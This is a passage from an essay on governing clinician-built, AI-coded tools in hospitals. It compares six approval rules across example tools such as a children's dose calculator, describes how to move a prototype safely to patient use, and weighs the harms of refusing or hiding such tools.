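*Physician-Led AI Development in Primary Care* (Nassehi, 2026) describes how a Norwegian family doctor vibe coded a chatbot that asked patients about their symptoms before an appointment. About 20 patients used it informally over a month in autumn 2025. Nassehi then abandoned it because it was a burden to run and simpler tools would do. A month with 20 patients could show whether people liked the chatbot, but by the 3/n rule it could not rule out a serious error in one conversation out of seven.

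### The six rules applied

The table applies each rule to the tools as their makers built them. The last case is a hypothetical program inside the health record that recommends treatment.

| Tool | Never in health care | Author only | Device status | Competent reader | Worst consequence (VIBE-HI) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's own study aid | Allowed, if studying isn't care | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed as a personal tool | Green | Allowed; needs little |
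| Proteomics website | Unclear, as it is for research | Allowed until others use it | Allowed | Allowed as a prototype | Green | Enough for exploring data |
| Seed inventory | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Orange | Partial: tried by hand only |
| Laser surgery calculator | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably a device | Forbidden | Orange or Red | Good for the formula, thin for the page |
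| Children's dose calculator | Forbidden | Forbidden | A device in the EU, debatable in the US | Forbidden | Red | None yet |
| Treatment advice in the health record | Forbidden | Forbidden | Often a device | Forbidden | Red | None, and it needs the most |

Every rule, sensibly read, allows the study aid, and almost nobody would let a hospital vibe code the treatment advice. The rules differ most over the seed inventory. Under a ban or the author-only rule, Memorial Sloan Kettering would have kept its old program, which recorded waste in a separate spreadsheet and had no log of who changed what. Under the device rule, the hospital could use the new program without further checks. I read VIBE-HI as rating the inventory orange, because it records which patient receives which seeds. That rating would let the physicist go ahead with an engineer and formal tests, both of which Wang and colleagues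 say their project lacked. VIBE-HI gives the most useful answer here, though following it takes some engineering time.

The dose calculator is a harder test for the reader rule. It would pass once a programmer had read and approved the code, even though it would still treat pounds as kilograms. Reading the code is useful, since the programmer might well have caught a leak of children's names, but the program would pass without anyone having watched a nurse use it.

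The evidence for the laser calculator includes data from 1,268 eyes and agreement with two statistics programs, but nearly all of it concerns the formula and not the page, which contains the prefilled boxes. The calculator would still look safe to a committee that counted only the amount of evidence. The evidence also comes from one center and from East Asian patients. In Harvard Chan School's *The Hard Part Isn't Vibe Coding*, an account of a panel discussion, Heather Mattie says teams should routinely ask which patients a tool was tested on and how it performs in subgroups. For the dose calculator, that means checking its performance separately in premature babies and heavy teenagers.

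Meyer's website shows a weakness in the author-only rule. It was a personal tool until he published the code, which gave it an audience he couldn't see even though the code itself hadn't changed, so it isn't enough for an author to apply the rule once at the beginning.

Of the six rules, the evidence rule comes closest to what patients need, because a child is equally safe with a sound program whether a person or an AI wrote it. But it is difficult to apply on a night shift, because the nurse cannot judge whether 300 clean uses are enough or whether the tests repeat the mistake in the code. The author-only rule is better for staff acting alone, since it only requires them to judge whether a mistake could affect anyone but themselves. A program that fails that rule should go to people who can weigh the evidence, and they can decide how much to ask for based on the worst consequence a mistake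 could have.

### From prototype to patients

The builder has to stop a prototype before it reaches patients, because at first nobody else knows it exists. The natural time to do this is when a colleague asks for the link. The builder can also make accidental use less likely by filling the prototype with invented patients, printing "not for patient care" across the results and setting the page to shut down after 30 days.

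A hospital needs someone who can take over a clinician's prototype. At Boston Children's Hospital, a group of clinicians and staff from IT, legal, finance and compliance keeps a list of AI projects, assesses their risks and decides which may move beyond the prototype. John Brownstein of the hospital told the Harvard panel that the worst case is a clinician who gets far along with a tool and then has to ask for forgiveness or favors to deploy it. He sharply distinguished making a prototype from running it across a hospital. Loading Dose AI's *The demo works. That's the easy part* (2026) mentions a cardiologist who built a working patient app in a week and then wrote in the journal NEJM AI about what the demo had left out.

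NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that English rules also require a manufacturer to have a clinical safety officer throughout development, so a hospital that builds its own tool needs one from the start. But nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance with the standards, according to an expert analysis in the journal BMJ Innovations, summarized by BMJ Group. A prototype may therefore go unchecked unless its builder asks for a review.

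Most of what is worth keeping from a prototype is what people learned from it. Ong and colleagues point out that a working version reveals awkward steps and hidden dependencies that a drawing can't. The team should keep those findings, the log of prompts and every input that gave a wrong answer. It can also keep any part that somebody has checked separately, such as the laser surgery formula.

The rest usually needs rebuilding from requirements that a clinician and an engineer have reviewed. For the laser calculator, the boxes would start empty, the page would not calculate until the surgeon had filled in every one, and the engineer would run all 318 test eyes through the page to confirm that it gave the same answers as the statistics program. The seed inventory probably doesn't need a complete rebuild, but it does need automatic tests of the decay equation against known values after every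 change, and a lock so that a colleague can't alter the equation with a prompt.

The new version should then run for a while without affecting anyone. On the children's ward, staff would work out and give each dose as usual, and a pharmacist would afterwards enter the weights into the calculator as staff had written them and compare the doses. A wrong answer would only waste a few minutes. Aman Bhandari, another member of the Harvard panel, recommends treating such projects as experiments, with a hypothesis, a plan, measurements and an endpoint. The ward should decide beforehand what result would end the trial, because after three months of work a team will be tempted to explain away one wrong dose.

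This kind of trial misses some mistakes, because a pharmacist at a quiet desk doesn't make the same ones as a nurse at four in the morning. After it, there has to be a short supervised period in which nurses use the calculator themselves and a second person works out every dose by hand before anyone gives the medicine.

For the calculator, a pharmacist could sign off on the dose rules and age limits, and an engineer could confirm that the version on the ward is the one that passed the tests. The clinical safety officer would accept the remaining risk on the hospital's behalf. Those signatures cover one version on one kind of ward, so if somebody asks an agent to add ibuprofen, the new version is unsigned. The hospital should also name a person who can withdraw the tool the same day, without calling a meeting, and tell staff what to use instead.

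### The cost of refusing

All of this takes time, and patients can also come to harm while a hospital waits. As an invented example, suppose staff get 1% of doses wrong on paper and would get 0.2% wrong with a well-tested calculator. At 40 doses a day, that is about 146 wrong doses a year against 29, so a committee that took a year to approve the calculator would have allowed about 117 avoidable errors. The nurse's original calculator would not bring this gain, because with one weight in 50 entered in pounds, it could show about 290 wrong doses a year. The example is a good reason for the committee to work quickly, but not for a hospital to skip its review.

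Many useful tools will never have a commercial maker. Ong and colleagues describe a "long tail" of clinical problems too specialized or too minor to attract investment. One of their examples is a web page that writes out a personal medicine schedule for a patient who goes home after surgery with several prescriptions. Without it, the patient relies on a handwritten list or memory. A schedule that omitted a drug would still look complete, so even this simple page needs a pharmacist's check.

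A Forbes article makes a more ambitious proposal. Tens of millions of patients have dangerously high blood pressure, and doctors typically see them only every three or four months. The article suggests that physicians vibe code simple tools for the time between visits, based on how they would manage the condition themselves. It notes that patients already take their questions to chatbots, citing OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. A careful doctor's tool might well be better than a chatbot. But a program that told patients to change their tablets would put people who can't judge its advice at risk, and in the United States it would probably count as a medical device. A page that only collects home readings for the doctor would meet much of the need with far less risk.

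Refusing vibe-coded tools often leaves staff with other unchecked software. Wang and colleagues report that medical physics departments have long depended on homemade programs in Excel and in MATLAB, a language for technical computing. These programs often become impossible to maintain once their author leaves, and a Windows update can stop them working overnight. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, nobody could make even small changes to the old inventory without its original developer. A rule that restricts only AI-written code does not protect patients from errors in a 15-year-old spreadsheet.

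Other institutions have the same backlog. *Vibe Coding in Production* (Basgen and Frain, 2026) describes seven vibe coded applications in use at Emerson College in Boston, including one that lets student help desk workers restore accounts. The college's staff don't read the code. They assume it is flawed, limit what it can do, and have someone who knows the work test it relentlessly. The account system saved the college $52,754 in vendor costs within months. A hospital could use the same method for software that orders stationery or tracks broken chairs, but not for the dose calculator, because a wrong dose could harm a patient before anyone notices the mistake, while a locked-out student can ring the help desk again the next morning.

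Hospitals can also buy software instead of building it. Moore (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Agentic AI are Changing Strategy for Commercial AI Adoption*, suggests building narrow administrative tools in-house and considering a thoroughly validated commercial product for high-risk clinical work. He argues that if a hospital's team can reproduce 80% of a product in a few weeks, the vendor should have to show what the rest is worth. For a dose calculator, the remaining 20% might be the validation, which the ward needs most and can least easily produce. Where a good product exists, the main downside of a strict rule against homemade calculators is the license fee.

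The rule does more harm if it leads people to hide their AI use. Many software developers already use AI tools that their employers prohibit. In September 2026, Tahoe Forest Health System in California learned that an employee had put emergency department records into ChatGPT to analyze them. According to Loading Dose AI, the data included surnames, diagnoses and arrival times. The health system restricted AI platforms on its network and retrained its staff. That was a natural response and may prevent another leak, but it doesn't provide the analysis the employee wanted, and staff can still use AI on a phone outside the hospital's network.

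A calculator that a nurse hides is more dangerous than the same calculator on a safety officer's list, because nobody will test it, correct it or suspect it if a child falls ill. If a hospital wants staff to report such tools, it has to offer them more than a refusal. It could give them an approved AI system, a set of invented patients to practice on, and a decision within days. If it rejects a nurse's calculator, it should also tell her which one she can use that night.
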